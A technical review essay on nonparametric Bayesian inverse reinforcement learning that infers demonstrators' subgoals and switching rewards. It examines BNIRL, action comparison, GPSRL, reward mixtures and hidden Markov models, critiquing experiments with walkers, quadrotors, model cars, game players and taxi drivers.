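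They chose the median because both models had large errors at the switches between labelled segments, and sometimes at the beginning and end of a recording. They attribute the errors at the switches to the labels, which are somewhat subjective there, and the others to recordings that started before the task or continued after it. This is reasonable, but the median can also hide other errors. If a recording has five phases of equal length, a model could put the subgoals of two phases in entirely the wrong place and still have a small median error.

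BNIRL's poor result is a median, so BNIRL must have placed the subgoal farther from the label for a large part of the typical recording. A few actions in the wrong group, like the slip on the robot's tenth step, would barely affect the median.

The labels are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know about intentions. They record where an observer would divide the path, so treating them as subgoals assumes that the person was aiming for the end of each segment. That is plausible for a motion between marked targets, but someone drawing a flower may be thinking of the shape of a petal, with the tip just a place where the hand turns round. A model that finds the tip agrees with the label but hasn't necessarily found what the person intended. Asking the demonstrators to name their targets before each motion would have given a better standard.

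The choice of tasks also favours ddBNIRL-T over BNIRL. In a drawing, one stroke normally finishes before the next begins, which matches the temporal prior. The experiment therefore shows that a correct assumption about timing helps a great deal. This result is useful because many human activities have the same structure. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a demonstrator alternates rapidly between goals.

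BNIRL was also a weak baseline for this purpose, because it was six years old by then and ignores time by design. The CRP is still in use, for example in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), but by 2018 several methods used hidden Markov models to divide demonstrations into phases. Šošić and colleagues discuss some of these methods but don't test any, so their experiment can't show whether the distance-dependent prior is better than other ways of accounting for time.

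Willibald and Lee compared BNIRL with newer methods on the box-pushing task, but did not test ddBNIRL. One method looks for the fewest waypoints that approximate the path with straight lines. It does no planning and infers no reward, yet it assigned 73.0% of the samples to the correct phase, compared with 41.8% for BNIRL. On a measure of how well the sequence of segments matched the true one, it scored 50.0 out of 100 and BNIRL scored 4.7. A geometric method like this might also find many of the segment ends in the KUKA drawings, so it is the most important missing baseline for the 70% figure.

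### Asking for the most useful demonstrations

In active learning, the learner picks a state and asks the demonstrator what to do there. The uncertainty in the model's predictions can guide that choice. Šošić and colleagues tested this on the random MDPs with 100 states. The learner began with one demonstrated action in a random state. After each answer, it updated its predictions and asked about the state where they were least certain. The demonstrator again took the best action 90% of the time.

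They tried three measures of uncertainty:

- the entropy of the predicted actions
- one minus the probability of the most probable action
- the gap between the two most probable actions, where a smaller gap means more uncertainty

These measures can disagree about which state to ask about. Suppose the model gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each in one state, and in another state gives four actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The gap is zero in the first state, so a learner that uses the gap asks about that one. A learner that uses entropy or the probability of the best action asks about the second.

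Averaged over 200 runs, choosing which states to ask about by any of the three measures reduced the value loss faster than choosing them at random. The comparison fairly tests whether the model's uncertainty carries useful information, since the random condition used the same model. But random choice is a weak baseline, and Šošić and colleagues did not compare their learner with other active methods.

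High entropy also doesn't always make a question worthwhile. An answer helps if the demonstrator's goal is uncertain. But entropy can also be high when the goal is clear and two routes to it are equally good, and then the answer only reveals which route the demonstrator happened to pick. Willibald and Lee separate uncertainty due to missing data from ordinary variation between demonstrations. When their robot stays too far from the positions in its training data, it continues under a person's supervision and collects more data. A subgoal learner could make a similar distinction by checking how much the predictions differ between candidate subgoals, instead of using only the average prediction.

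Active learning of this kind also needs a demonstrator who can answer questions about isolated states. This is easy in a simulation and feasible with an arm that someone can move into position, but impractical for a car in the middle of a turn. The method also assumes that each question has one answer. To say which way the robot should leave the middle of the hall, a demonstrator would have to know which rooms it had already visited. Without that information, the answers would conflict, the entropy would stay high, and the learner would probably keep querying the same cell.

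## Large and continuous state spaces: pedestrians, a quadrotor and a model car

BNIRL scores actions using Q-values, and calculating them exactly requires planning over the whole state space. This is impractical even for a quadrotor (a four-rotor helicopter) simplified to move only in a vertical plane. Its state has six components: two coordinates, a tilt angle, and their rates of change. Michini considers a grid with steps of 1 cm, 1 cm/s, π/16 radians and π/16 radians per second. One square metre then contains 100 × 100 positions and 32 angles, or 320,000 poses. With velocities of up to 1 m/s in either direction, each of the two velocity components takes 200 values, which gives 12.8 billion states before counting rotation rates.

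On the 400-cell grid, BNIRL took 15.3 seconds to plan for at most 75 candidate subgoals, or at least 0.2 seconds for each. Even if planning time grew only in proportion to the number of states, planning for one candidate would take about two months with 10 billion states. The later KUKA study avoided this problem by reducing the arm's motion to two coordinates.

Michini's thesis has three substitutes for exact Q-values, which require different things from the analyst:

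| Method | Basis for scoring an action | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time dynamic programming | Q-values calculated only near the demonstration | a finite set of states and their transition probabilities |
| Action comparison | distance from the action a controller would take | a controller that can head for any subgoal |
| Gaussian process subgoal reward learning (GPSRL) | Q-values interpolated between recorded states | a model of the dynamics |

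### Planning only near the demonstration

Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) calculates values only for states that an agent is likely to need. Michini's version has five steps for each candidate subgoal:

1. Start with the states in the demonstration and every state reachable from them in one move.
2. Run value iteration on this set.
3. From a random demonstrated state, simulate an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value.
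4. Add every state the agent passes through, and every state reachable from those in one move.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a simulation adds nothing new.

If a robot crosses a large car park, the algorithm computes values only for a strip around its path, so making the car park ten times as large need not add any computation.

However, the stopping rule can make the algorithm miss shortcuts. Suppose someone walks round three sides of a courtyard although a path leads straight across it. The result depends on the value that the algorithm assumes for states it hasn't added yet, which Michini does not specify. If it assumes zero, the simulated agent avoids the courtyard and follows the demonstrator round the outside, and the algorithm stops without finding the shortcut. The detour then looks like the best way to the far side, so BNIRL may miss a subgoal that the walker took the detour to visit.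 Assuming high values would send the simulated agent into the courtyard, but it would also make the algorithm add many more states.

Michini timed BNIRL and Abbeel and Ng's method on grids of 100 to 1,000,000 cells, first with full value iteration and then with RTDP. RTDP was slower on small grids, where its simulations take longer than the planning they save. Beyond 1,000 cells, RTDP was roughly ten times faster for both methods, though the two planners could not be compared at a million cells because full value iteration would have taken weeks. Policy loss was only slightly higher with RTDP. Since Abbeel and Ng's method gained about as much as BNIRL, the speed-up supports using RTDP rather than using subgoals.

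According to Michini, the computation now scales with the size of the demonstration, not the size of the state space. The test doesn't separate the two, because each demonstration went from one random cell to another, and such trips are longer on larger grids. With eight directions and no walls, the average trip takes about 5 moves on a 10 by 10 grid and 467 on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. On the larger grid, BNIRL therefore has about a hundred times as many candidates, and the plan for each one covers a longer strip. Keeping the demonstration the same while enlarging the grid would have tested the claim directly. The test also doesn't show whether RTDP makes it harder to find several subgoals, because every demonstration had a single destination.

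RTDP still needs a grid, so it doesn't solve the quadrotor problem either. In six dimensions, each cell has 3⁶ − 1 = 728 neighbours, so even a narrow strip around a flight path contains a huge number of states. Michini considers such a grid unwieldy even for approximate planning.

### Comparing actions with a simple controller

Michini and colleagues do without both Q-values and grids. Their rule compares the demonstrator's action with the action of a simple automatic controller that is heading for the subgoal:

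P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β ‖a − a_c(s, g)‖)

Here a_c(s, g) is the controller's action in state s when its target is g, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance. In the experiments, states are positions or poses, actions are velocities, and the controller commands a velocity pointing from the current state to the subgoal.

For example, suppose a demonstrator flies a quadrotor to the right at 0.5 m/s, and the controller also flies at 0.5 m/s. If the subgoal is on the right, the two velocities are identical and the action scores 1. If the subgoal is directly above, the controller would fly up, so the velocities differ by 0.71 m/s and the action scores 0.0008 at β = 10. The subgoal on the right is therefore about 1,200 times as likely, other things being equal.

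Two errors in print could mislead anyone who implements this rule. *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (Maske, Kieson and colleagues, 2016) reproduces it without the minus sign, which would make an action more probable the more it differed from the controller's. Michini's thesis wrongly says that the scale of the distance doesn't matter because the sampler normalizes the probabilities. Normalizing removes a constant that multiplies every probability, but the scale of the distance is inside the exponent, where it acts exactly like β. Suppose an action is 0.1 m/s from the controller's choice for one subgoal and 0.5 m/s from its choice for another. At β = 10, the odds in favour of the first subgoal are about 55 to 1. If the analyst records the same velocities in centimetres per second and keeps β at 10, the odds become more than 10¹⁷³ to 1. If the state includes an angle, the analyst must also decide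 how much rotation is equivalent to a given change in speed.

The controller's speed also matters. Michini says only that the commanded velocity is proportional to the difference between the subgoal and the current state. Taken literally, the controller goes faster when the subgoal is farther away. If it moves at one metre per second for every metre of distance, someone moving steadily at 0.5 m/s always seems to be heading for a point half a metre ahead. With a fixed speed, every point straight ahead fits equally well. The published results make more sense with a fixed speed.

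With a fixed speed, action comparison also avoids some of the softmax rule's problems. The score depends on the direction of the subgoal, but not on its distance or on whether it is next to a wall. If the demonstrator could have chosen any velocity, the constant missing from the formula is the same for every subgoal, so omitting it does not affect how the subgoals compare.

The drawback is that the controller does no planning. If someone walks round a building to a door on the other side, most of their steps do not point at the door, so the model needs an additional subgoal at each corner. These subgoals describe bends in the path, whether or not the walker cared about them. Michini suggests refining the controller when more is known about the demonstrator. A controller that could find a route round the building would remove the false subgoals, but it would require the planning that action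 comparison was meant to avoid.

### Walkers in an atrium

Michini first tried action comparison on tracking data from people walking through the Informatics Forum, a university building in Edinburgh. The data were 1,000 state-action pairs from people who entered at the upper right of the map and mostly went to one of four places. The states were their positions, and the actions were velocities calculated from the tracking data. With β = 10, BNIRL settled on five subgoals after about 400 iterations. Four were at the expected places, and Michini attributes the fifth, at the lower right, to noise in the velocities. This is plausible, but he does not report a run with smoother velocities to check it.

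Encouragingly, even this crude controller worked on real people, who have to walk around one another. But the task was easier than it may seem, because most of the walks led to one of four well-separated places and the recordings included the end of each walk, so the correct destinations were among the candidates. A stricter test would have removed the last part of each walk and checked whether the model could still predict where the person was going.

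The pedestrian data also don't test the main idea of BNIRL, that one demonstrator may have several goals in turn, because the different goals mostly belonged to different people. Šošić and colleagues describe several earlier methods that group whole trajectories by their reward functions, including one that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Such a method would suit these data at least as well, and it would have the advantage of using the information about which steps came from the same person. BNIRL treats the 1,000 pairs separately, so it can assign one person's successive steps to different destinations, and it probably does so near the entrance, where the routes have hardly begun to diverge.

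### Flying a path demonstrated by hand

The quadrotor experiments took place at MIT's RAVEN facility, an indoor test area with motion-tracking cameras. A single demonstrator moved a quadrotor by hand with its motors off while the cameras recorded its pose and velocity, which Michini reduced to 20 samples per second. BNIRL inferred the subgoals by action comparison. In two of the three experiments, an autonomous quadrotor then flew to the subgoals as waypoints.

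The first demonstration was a path with four corners, and BNIRL found one subgoal at each corner. This fits the rule, because on a straight side every recorded velocity points at the next corner, and the corner is the only recorded position ahead of all the others on that side. The autonomous flight followed the demonstrated path closely.

In the second demonstration, the person moved back and forth at random between the corners of a square. The recorded path looks tangled, but BNIRL again found the four corners. This is the best evidence in the three experiments for grouping actions without regard to time, because movements toward the same corner are evidence for the same subgoal however far apart they occur. A method that only divided the recording into consecutive pieces would have needed another step to group the pieces that ended at the same corner. But BNIRL's result doesn't include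 the order of the visits, so a robot given only the four corners could not repeat the demonstration.

The third demonstration was a flip. BNIRL found two subgoals, one at the bottom of the path and one at the top, where the quadrotor was upside down. The autonomous quadrotor then performed the flip. This short description of the manoeuvre leaves out the direction of rotation. From upside down, the quadrotor can reach the same upright subgoal at the bottom by rotating in either direction, but one direction completes the flip and the other undoes it. Something other than the subgoals must determine the direction, such as the flight controller or the quadrotor's existing rotation.

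Sampling took about three seconds in each experiment, and the whole process from demonstration to flight took about ten seconds on one computer. This is much faster than planning because calculating the controller's action for a subgoal is a subtraction. The demonstration also doesn't have to be physically possible for a flying quadrotor, so a person can safely show a flip by hand without being able to fly one. However, the system learned just a short list of poses, and it could fly the result only because it already had a good flight controller.

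Maske and colleagues criticize the evidence for action comparison because it comes from a very basic manoeuvre with four waypoints. They wanted to teach people to use a scale-model excavator with four joints to load a truck. They first recorded whether each joint was turning one way, the other way or staying still. Of the 81 possible combinations, only 14 occurred in the task. They then merged each stretch with the same combination into a single state-action pair, which reduced a long recording to a short list of pairs.

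They also replaced Gibbs sampling with a faster method that opens a new group whenever a point is too far from the centre of every existing group. In an experiment with 113 people, instructions based on expert demonstrations significantly improved learners' speed, safety and retention. Subgoals can therefore be useful for teaching, but the simplification weakens the inference. Grouping states by distance identifies similar positions of the excavator, whereas BNIRL infers where the expert was heading, and two similar positions can be part of movements toward different places.

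### Rewards that spread over a neighbourhood

Action comparison requires a suitable controller, and for a car sliding sideways through a turn, designing one may be the hardest part of the problem. GPSRL instead requires a model of the dynamics, a function f(s, a) that gives the state after action a in state s. It uses this model to find which actions lead to each subgoal.

A reward at a single point doesn't work in a continuous space, because a moving vehicle almost never passes through exactly that point. GPSRL therefore spreads the reward over a neighbourhood using a Gaussian process, a way of estimating a whole function from a few of its values. The estimate depends on a kernel, which specifies how closely the function's values at two points are related. Each subgoal reward is a Gaussian process with one known value, r at the subgoal g. With the kernel that Michini uses, and no measurement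 noise, the estimated reward is

R_g(s) = r × exp(−½ Σₖ ((sₖ − gₖ)/ℓₖ)²), summing over the components k of the state

The length scale ℓₖ determines how quickly the reward falls as component k moves away from its value at the subgoal. The reward is 61% of r at one length scale away and about 1% at three. If the length scales are too large, an ordinary left turn and a skidding one may have rewards too similar for the model to distinguish them.

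Michini sets the kernel parameters by maximizing the probability of the known values under the Gaussian process. This standard technique can't determine the length scales of a subgoal reward, because they affect only the relation between values at different points, and here there is only one point. The analyst has to choose the length scales or take them from another part of the model.

As in BNIRL, the candidate subgoals come from the demonstration. A recording with 100 samples per second contains many nearly identical states, so GPSRL keeps a state only if it is more than a distance ε from every state already kept. For example, if the state were only a speed, a car accelerating smoothly from 0 to 2 m/s would provide about 20 candidates at ε = 0.1 m/s, whether the recording had 200 samples or 2,000. Halving ε would roughly double the number of candidates, and GPSRL has to plan for each one.

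The planning method is Gaussian process dynamic programming, a form of value iteration for continuous states. It uses the same thinned list of states as its support points. In each round, the algorithm calculates where different actions would lead from every support point, estimates the values there from the current Gaussian process, and fits a new Gaussian process to the improved values. A few support points can be enough. In an example on a 40 by 40 grid, Michini approximated a value function's 1,600 values from 16 points with an average error of 3.5%. Three points placed by hand at the function's peaks gave an error of 5.9%.

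Such estimates are reliable only near the support points, which all lie on the demonstrator's path. Far from them, a Gaussian process of this kind returns to zero, so an action that leads to an unfamiliar state looks worthless even if it is an excellent way to reach the subgoal. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers the rewards of several interacting agents from fixed recordings, has a similar limitation. It warns that demonstrations provide little evidence about rewards outside the observed states, so estimates there depend largely on the method's assumptions.

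The likelihood divides exp(βQ) by its largest value over all actions, as in the β sweep with three turns. GPSRL searches for this maximum by trying several actions spaced evenly across the allowed range. If the demonstrator's action is better than all of these, its score is greater than 1, so the spacing should be fine enough to make this rare. The rest is the same as in BNIRL.

### Six manoeuvres in thirty seconds

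Michini tested GPSRL on a 30-second recording of a radio-controlled car. A demonstrator used a joystick to drive it straight, through ordinary turns and through drifting turns, in which the car slides sideways. The state consisted of the car's forward speed, sideways speed, rate of heading change and wheel speed. The actions were a steering angle and a commanded wheel speed. The dynamics came from a basic model of a car with slipping wheels, with parameters estimated from test drives.

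At β = 25, GPSRL found six subgoals within about 200 iterations. Michini labelled them stopped, straight, left turn, right turn, left drifting turn and right drifting turn. Each subgoal is a list of four numbers, so the labels are Michini's interpretation, but they fit the recording well.

None of the four components describes where the car is or which way it faces, so a left turn by the door can have exactly the same state as a left turn by the window. The subgoals are therefore manoeuvres rather than places, and the model can describe many laps of an oval track with just two of them, one for the straight and one for the turn. GPSRL also could not have found a destination in this experiment, even if the driver had one, because the state does not distinguish turning left to reach a parking space from turning left to avoid a wall.

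To infer destinations, an analyst has to include position in the state. The same turn in two places would then be two different states, and the model might no longer group them as one manoeuvre. So the analyst's choice of state components, made before seeing any results, largely determines what kind of intention the method can infer.

A manoeuvre also differs from a place because a driver who holds a steady turn is at the subgoal for as long as the turn lasts, whereas the robot in the hall reaches the east room and leaves. Many of the actions in such a group keep the car's speed and rate of turning the same.

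The evidence for six manoeuvres came from the likelihood, because the CRP prior strongly favoured a single group. Thirty seconds at 100 samples per second gives 3,000 state-action pairs. For that many pairs, the expected number of groups under a CRP with η = 0.001, the value Michini used, is about 1.01, and the prior probability of exactly six is about 3 in 10 trillion.

η is not the only obstacle to a new group. To move an action from a group of 2,500 to a group of 500 with better than even odds, the smaller group's subgoal has to make the action more than five times as probable. At β = 25, this requires only a small difference in Q: the action must fall short of the best one by about 0.064 less under the new subgoal than under the old. At β = 5 it would have to be 0.32. The result therefore depends on β, and also on the dynamics model and the length scales, which affect the Q-values.

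Michini points out that most groups consisted of long, unbroken stretches of the recording, although the CRP doesn't favour them. But samples taken a hundredth of a second apart have almost the same state and action, so they have almost the same probability under every subgoal and usually end up in the same group. A car with a smoothly changing speed would produce unbroken stretches even if its driver had no plan.

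Michini then recorded ten more 30-second drives, with instructions to include the same kinds of behaviour, and added them to the data one at a time. Over 25 trials, the average number of subgoals stayed within two standard deviations of six. A method that splits a manoeuvre whenever the driver performs it slightly differently would find more subgoals as the data accumulate. The expected number of groups under the CRP is still only about 1.01 for 30,000 pairs, so the prior alone wouldn't have caused such an increase.

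However, Michini reports only the number of subgoals, not whether they were the same six manoeuvres each time. The experiment also doesn't show that GPSRL would detect a new manoeuvre. Adding a drive in reverse would have tested this, since it would have increased the correct number of subgoals.

### From subgoals to driving

To make the car drive by itself, Michini converts each subgoal into an option that starts near the recorded states in its group and stops within ε of the subgoal. GPSRL has already estimated the Q-values that determine the option's policy, so the conversion requires no further learning. The same ε is used to thin out the candidates, so increasing it to save computation also lets the options stop farther from their subgoals.

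This stopping rule works better for subgoals that are places than for subgoals that are manoeuvres. Taken literally, it ends a left turn as soon as the car is turning at about the right rate. To complete the turn, the car has to keep following the policy after reaching the subgoal, and something outside the option has to decide when the car has turned far enough.

Michini shows the car driving three of the six manoeuvres autonomously, on paths that closely match the original ones. He compares the paths by eye and doesn't measure the error. The match is good evidence for the dynamics model and the planning, since slipping tyres are hard to model and the car made no practice runs. It is weaker evidence that the driver had these subgoals, because an engineer could have entered the speeds and turning rate of a left turn by hand, run the same planning method and obtained the same option. The experiment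 shows that a subgoal contains enough information to reproduce a manoeuvre, given a model of the car.

Reproducing the whole drive would also require a rule for choosing the next manoeuvre, which GPSRL doesn't learn. In a 2015 journal article on both BNIRL and GPSRL, Michini, Thomas Walsh, Ali-Akbar Agha-Mohammadi and Jonathan How describe a demonstration as several distinct subtasks "chained together". In the thesis, the order of these subtasks comes from the recording rather than the model. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) makes the order part of the likelihood, so an agent receives a reward at the final destination only after achieving its subgoals in sequence. It also infers several such sequences from a series of recordings, whereas Michini and colleagues' method learns a single sequence from one recording.

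Some later methods require less knowledge of the dynamics but more help with the demonstration. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward for each subtask from videos that don't record the robot's actions. But the videos must already be divided into subtasks, which BNIRL and GPSRL do automatically. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers the subtasks and their order, but needs a planner that can work out both the steps of a task and the movements for each step.

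## Demonstrators whose rewards switch

BNIRL, ddBNIRL and GPSRL describe every aim as a subgoal. But a driver who avoids motorways has a preference that lasts the whole journey and isn't tied to a particular place. A subgoal model could reproduce it only as a series of points along the smaller roads. Other models give each group a full reward function over many features. Such a reward can explain more behaviour, so it needs to change less often. Some of these models let the reward differ only between trajectories, each of which is one continuous recording. Others let it switch during a trajectory, as when a mouse drinks and then heads for home.

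### One reward for each trajectory

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, group whole trajectories with a CRP. Each group has a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as which lane a car is in and whether it hits another car. The weights have independent priors, for example normal distributions, and the softmax rule gives the probability of every action. The posterior is

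P(z, r | X) ∝ P(z) × ∏ₖ P(rₖ) × ∏ₘ P(Xₘ | r(zₘ))

where zₘ is the group of trajectory Xₘ and rₖ is the reward of group k. This is a Dirichlet process mixture, the general name for a model that attaches a parameter to each group of a CRP.

Grouping whole trajectories combines weak evidence from many actions. Suppose every action in a 40-step trajectory is 1.5 times as probable under one reward as under another. A single action gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which a difference in group size can easily outweigh, but all 40 together give odds of about 11 million to 1. However, the model can't assign different rewards to the four times the robot in the hall leaves the middle cell, because they belong to one trajectory.

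Since the weights are continuous, there is no finite list of rewards to plan for in advance. Choi and Kim use a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, which proposes changes and then accepts or rejects them:

1. For each trajectory, propose a group by the CRP rule, drawing a reward from the prior if the group is new. If the trajectory is at least as probable under the proposed reward, accept. If it is only half as probable, accept with probability one half.
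2. For each group, propose a reward a short way up the gradient of the log posterior, plus some random noise, and accept or reject it by a similar rule.

Each new reward still requires planning, but the sampler never has to run IRL to completion. Choi and Kim found the sampler much faster than an earlier expectation-maximization (EM) method by Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. That method alternates between estimating the groups and refitting their rewards, running IRL several times in each iteration.

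One test had three simulated drivers on a three-lane road. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right, while the third drove more slowly and hit other cars on purpose. Each driver provided three 40-step trajectories. The error was the value a driver would lose by following the learned policy instead of the optimal one. It was 0.35 for Choi and Kim's method with a uniform prior, and 0.52 for Bayesian IRL applied to each trajectory separately. EM had an error of 4.53 with a maximum of three groups, the correct number, and 0.89 with a maximum of six. It tended to get stuck in poor solutions, so knowing the number of groups didn't help, and its bad groupings led to larger errors than treating each trajectory separately.

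In another test, four people with different styles each played the video game *Mario Bros* three times. Choi and Kim count one error, in which the sampler grouped one of the coin collector's games with the expert's. But the sampler also put one of the enemy killer's games in a group of its own, which gave five groups for four players. The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings by the pairs of items that both put together. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Calculated from the published assignments, it is 0.63 for Choi and Kim's method and 0.33 for EM, so the sampler's two errors among 12 games reduce the index by more than a third.

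The model can also interpret a new trajectory without starting again. Under the CRP rule, the trajectory either shares an existing group's reward or has its own. To save computation, Choi and Kim represent all possible new rewards by the single most probable one given the trajectory and the prior. This overestimates the probability of a new kind of demonstrator, because an exact calculation would average over all the rewards in the prior, most of which would fit the trajectory badly.

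### A parallel sampler that loses track of its groups

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, from July 2026, reimplements Choi and Kim's model and tests it on a 10 by 10 grid of coloured objects. One type of simulated demonstrator liked red objects and avoided blue ones, and the other did the reverse. Given ten 20-step trajectories from each type, one run of 500 sweeps correctly sorted all 20 by type (adjusted Rand index of 1).

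This perfect score depended on when the sampler stopped. A run of 300 sweeps with the same settings ended with three groups and an index of 0.458. The recovered rewards were also poor, even though the sampler had detected that the demonstrators' rewards differed. After every weight vector was scaled to length 1, the average distance between the true and estimated rewards was 1.355. Perpendicular vectors of that length are 1.41 apart, so the estimates pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones.

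A third type liked black objects and avoided green ones. With all three types, the index fell to 0.58, and values of η from 5 to 15 did not improve it. The default grid had no blue objects, so the demonstrators who liked blue could only avoid red, and their paths overlapped with those of the third type. Only one of 20 other random grids had red, blue and black objects, and the index there was 0.48. The paper reports the correct number of groups in every run, but on that grid the sampler found three groups only between sweeps 150 and 250 and then kept merging two of them. If two rewards lead to nearly the same actions, changing the prior can do little to separate them.

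To speed up sampling, the researchers divided the trajectories among several workers and merged the results after each sweep. The table shows runs of 100 sweeps with two types of demonstrator.

| Workers | Time (s) | Speed-up | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

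At the greatest speed-up, the grouping was little better than random. Each worker adjusts its own copy of every reward, and the merging step treats two copies as the same group only if their weights agree to within a millionth. The copies soon differ by more than that, so one group becomes several. With 16 workers, the sampler returned 16 to 18 groups.

The researchers suggest updating the rewards in one central process, which would stop the drift, but they did not test this. A smaller error would remain because each assignment under the CRP depends on the current group sizes, and workers that reassign trajectories at the same time use sizes that don't include each other's changes.

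### Rewards chosen by a hidden Markov chain

To let the reward switch during a trajectory, many researchers use a hidden Markov model (HMM). The current reward is an unobserved variable zₜ whose next value depends only on its present one:

P(a, z | s) = ∏ₜ P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) × P(aₜ | sₜ, R(zₜ)), multiplying over time steps

The transition probabilities P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) can make rewards persist. Suppose a robot has two possible goals, one east and one north, and keeps its current goal with probability 0.95 at each step. On its way east, it takes one step north, which has probability 0.1 under the eastern goal and 0.9 under the northern one. Treating the step as a slip gives 0.95² × 0.1 = 0.090. Treating it as a switch to the northern goal and back gives 0.05² × 0.9 = 0.002, so the slip is about 40 times as probable.

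An ordinary HMM has a fixed number of rewards. Šošić and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Amit Surana and Kunal Srivastava that removes this limit. Each hidden state is an MDP with its own reward, and the prior is a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process. This prior has an unlimited list of rewards with overall popularities wⱼ, and each reward has its own set of transition probabilities centred on those popularities, with an extra weight k for staying put. The expected probability of keeping reward j is

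(c × wⱼ + k) / (c + k)

where c controls how closely the transition probabilities follow the popularities. If wⱼ = 0.2, c = 5 and k = 0, the expected probability of staying is 0.2, and at that value a reward lasts 1.25 steps on average. If k = 45, the probability is 0.92 and a reward lasts 12.5 steps. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, explain why this matters. Plain Dirichlet process mixtures, including BNIRL, tend to create redundant groups and switch rapidly among them, which makes the results hard to interpret.

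Surana and Srivastava tested their model on simulated surveillance. Pravesh Ranchod, Benjamin Rosman and George Konidaris extended the model in 2015 with a beta process, which lets each trajectory use its own subset of a shared list of rewards. In the simplest version of this prior, the n-th trajectory uses each existing reward with probability m/n, where m is the number of earlier trajectories that used that reward. The trajectory also adds a random number of new rewards, with mean c/n for a constant c.

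For example, if c = 3 and six of nine recorded drives include a left turn, the tenth includes one with probability 0.6 and adds 0.3 new manoeuvres on average. Each drive has three manoeuvres on average, and ten drives have about 8.8 different ones in total. The model needs no left-turn transition probabilities for a drive without left turns, and it infers a single left-turn reward from all the drives that include them.

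The drawback is computation time. Šošić and colleagues point out that Ranchod and colleagues' sampler has to run IRL several times in each Gibbs step. BNIRL takes about 0.2 seconds per plan on the 400-cell grid. At that speed, a sampler that tries one new reward for each of three groups in each of 500 sweeps computes 1,500 plans in five minutes. If it instead runs IRL for each group in each sweep, and each run needs 50 plans, it computes 75,000 plans, which takes more than four hours.

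Šošić and colleagues argue that subgoal rewards avoid this computation without losing generality, because enough subgoals together can produce equally complex behaviour. They are right about the behaviour, but a dozen subgoals along minor roads don't represent a driver's dislike of motorways and would be no use in another town.

### Taxi drivers who change their minds

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) lets the probability of switching rewards depend on where the demonstrator is. The paper's motivating example is a driver who plans to take a motorway to lunch and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect.

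Their model has no prior over the number of rewards, which the analyst must fix in advance. Each reward is a weighted sum of state features. The algorithm is a form of EM:

1. Calculate the probability that each reward was active at each step, given the whole trajectory and the current estimates.
2. Adjust the weights of each reward by gradient ascent, counting each action in proportion to the probability that the reward was active. This requires value iteration every time the weights change.
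3. Re-estimate the initial and switching probabilities in the same way, and repeat.

Because EM can get stuck, the researchers started it from 20 random points and kept the best result. They then used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of hidden values, to divide each trajectory into segments.

Estimating a separate switching probability for every state would require a lot of data, so the model can predict the probabilities from a few features. In a simulation on a 5 by 5 grid, the demonstrator gave up on its destination with probability 0.269 at each barrier. Nguyen and colleagues removed every trajectory that visited one particular barrier, and the model still estimated the switching probability at that barrier very accurately.

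The main test used GPS records of 59 taxis in Singapore that made the same trip through a network of 193 road segments. The model used two rewards, because two of the three were similar when three were tried. One reward strongly favoured getting closer to the destination, while the other favoured a detour along Depot Road or Jalan Bukit Merah. Taxi speed predicted the switches. A driver following the detour reward tended to keep it at low speed and switch to the direct one at high speed. The method also fitted the trajectories better than EM clustering with one reward per trajectory, which found two versions of the direct reward and missed the detour.

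These results show that the reward can change partway through a trip, but the role of speed is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues attribute one driver's low speed to the upward slope of a slip road, and that driver switched rewards when turning off the road. Speed may therefore have indicated where the taxi was instead of influencing the driver's decision. The measure of fit also covered all 59 trajectories, including those the algorithm had learned from.

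The model assumes that the demonstrator always acts as though the current reward will never change. Nguyen and colleagues justify this by noting that drivers can't plan around conditions they haven't yet observed, such as traffic. The assumption is less reasonable for a driver who intends to buy petrol and then go home, because the best petrol station depends on where home is. BNIRL and the other switching models in this section make the same assumption.

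### Learned transitions or closeness in time

ddBNIRL-T has no transition probabilities to learn, which matters most when the demonstrator repeats itself. If the robot in the hall makes ten rounds, its recording has 39 switches between the four goals, enough for an HMM to predict the dock as soon as the robot has finished in the west room. ddBNIRL-T would expect the robot to keep its most recent goal, because those actions are the closest in time.

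With a single round, there are only three switches from which to estimate the 12 free transition probabilities that four goals require. The HMM's prior therefore determines most of these probabilities, so ddBNIRL-T loses little by omitting them.

Returning to an old goal is easier in an HMM because the time since the last visit has no effect, whereas ddBNIRL-T needs the constant κ to link two distant stretches of the recording. However, if the robot in an HMM keeps its goal with probability 0.9 at every step, the most probable duration of a goal is a single step, even though the average is ten. This is a poor description of a robot that always drives ten steps to the next room. Making the switching probability depend on the state, as Nguyen and colleagues do, helps if the robot switches goals when it arrives.

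The rewards, rather than the hidden Markov chain, account for most of the computation needed to rerun IRL. An HMM limited to subgoal rewards could plan once for each candidate subgoal, as BNIRL does, and still learn the order of the goals. With 75 recorded actions and three known subgoals, calculating the probability of each subgoal at each step would take about 75 × 3² = 675 operations. Comparing such a model with ddBNIRL-T would show whether using closeness in time has any advantage over simply assuming that subgoals tend to persist.

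### Mice in a labyrinth

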